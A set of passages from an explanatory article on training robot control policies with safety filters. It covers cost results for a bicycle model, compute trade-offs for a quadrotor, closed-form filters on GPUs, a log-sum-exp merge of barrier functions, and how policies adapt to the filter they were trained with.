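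The measured gain from training with a lightweight filter is small. He and colleagues trained their bicycle-model policy with and without the line-search filter in the loop. Including it reduced the total cost from 4.798 to 4.732 (1.4%) with the set of 30 ellipses, from 4.808 to 4.748 (1.2%) with the mixed set of 30 pieces, and from 4.963 to 4.770 (3.9%) with the coarsest set. All three policies trained with the filter had a slightly lower cost than the unfiltered policy (4.776), even though that policy was free to break the constraints. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

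### What a closed formula adds to training

In the quadrotor simulation, training with all the modifications needed 2.5 times fewer steps to exceed a return of 200, but each step took five times as long, so the total computing time roughly doubled. The trade is still worthwhile on a physical machine, where steps are slow and crashes are expensive. In a fast simulation, it is worthwhile only if the filter needs little computation.

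Chen and colleagues simulate 512 trajectories for each parameter update, with a time step of 0.02 s. If each trajectory lasted 10 s, the filter would have to correct 256,000 commands per update. A closed formula keeps this computation small because it needs only a few operations per command. Those operations are the same for every command, which suits a graphics processor.

A formula is also easier to differentiate. With the half-space formula or the line search, training can apply the chain rule to each operation in turn, instead of computing how the solution of an optimisation problem shifts when the policy changes, as a solver requires.

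To keep a single formula with several obstacles, Chen and colleagues merge their barrier functions into

h = −(1/β) ln(Σ exp(−βh_j)).

This smooth function is never larger than the smallest h_j, so its safe set lies inside the original one. With M functions, it is below the smallest h_j by at most (ln M)/β. For the five ellipses and four sides of the box, with β = 5, the difference is up to 0.44, which can close a narrow gap between obstacles. A larger β reduces this difference but makes the function bend more sharply where two obstacles are equally close.

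A policy trained with a safety filter adapts to that particular filter. If an engineer later shrinks the cart's safe set for wet roads, the safety proof still covers the old policy, but the new filter brakes sooner than the one used in training. The policy may stall or chatter until the engineer retrains it with the new filter.
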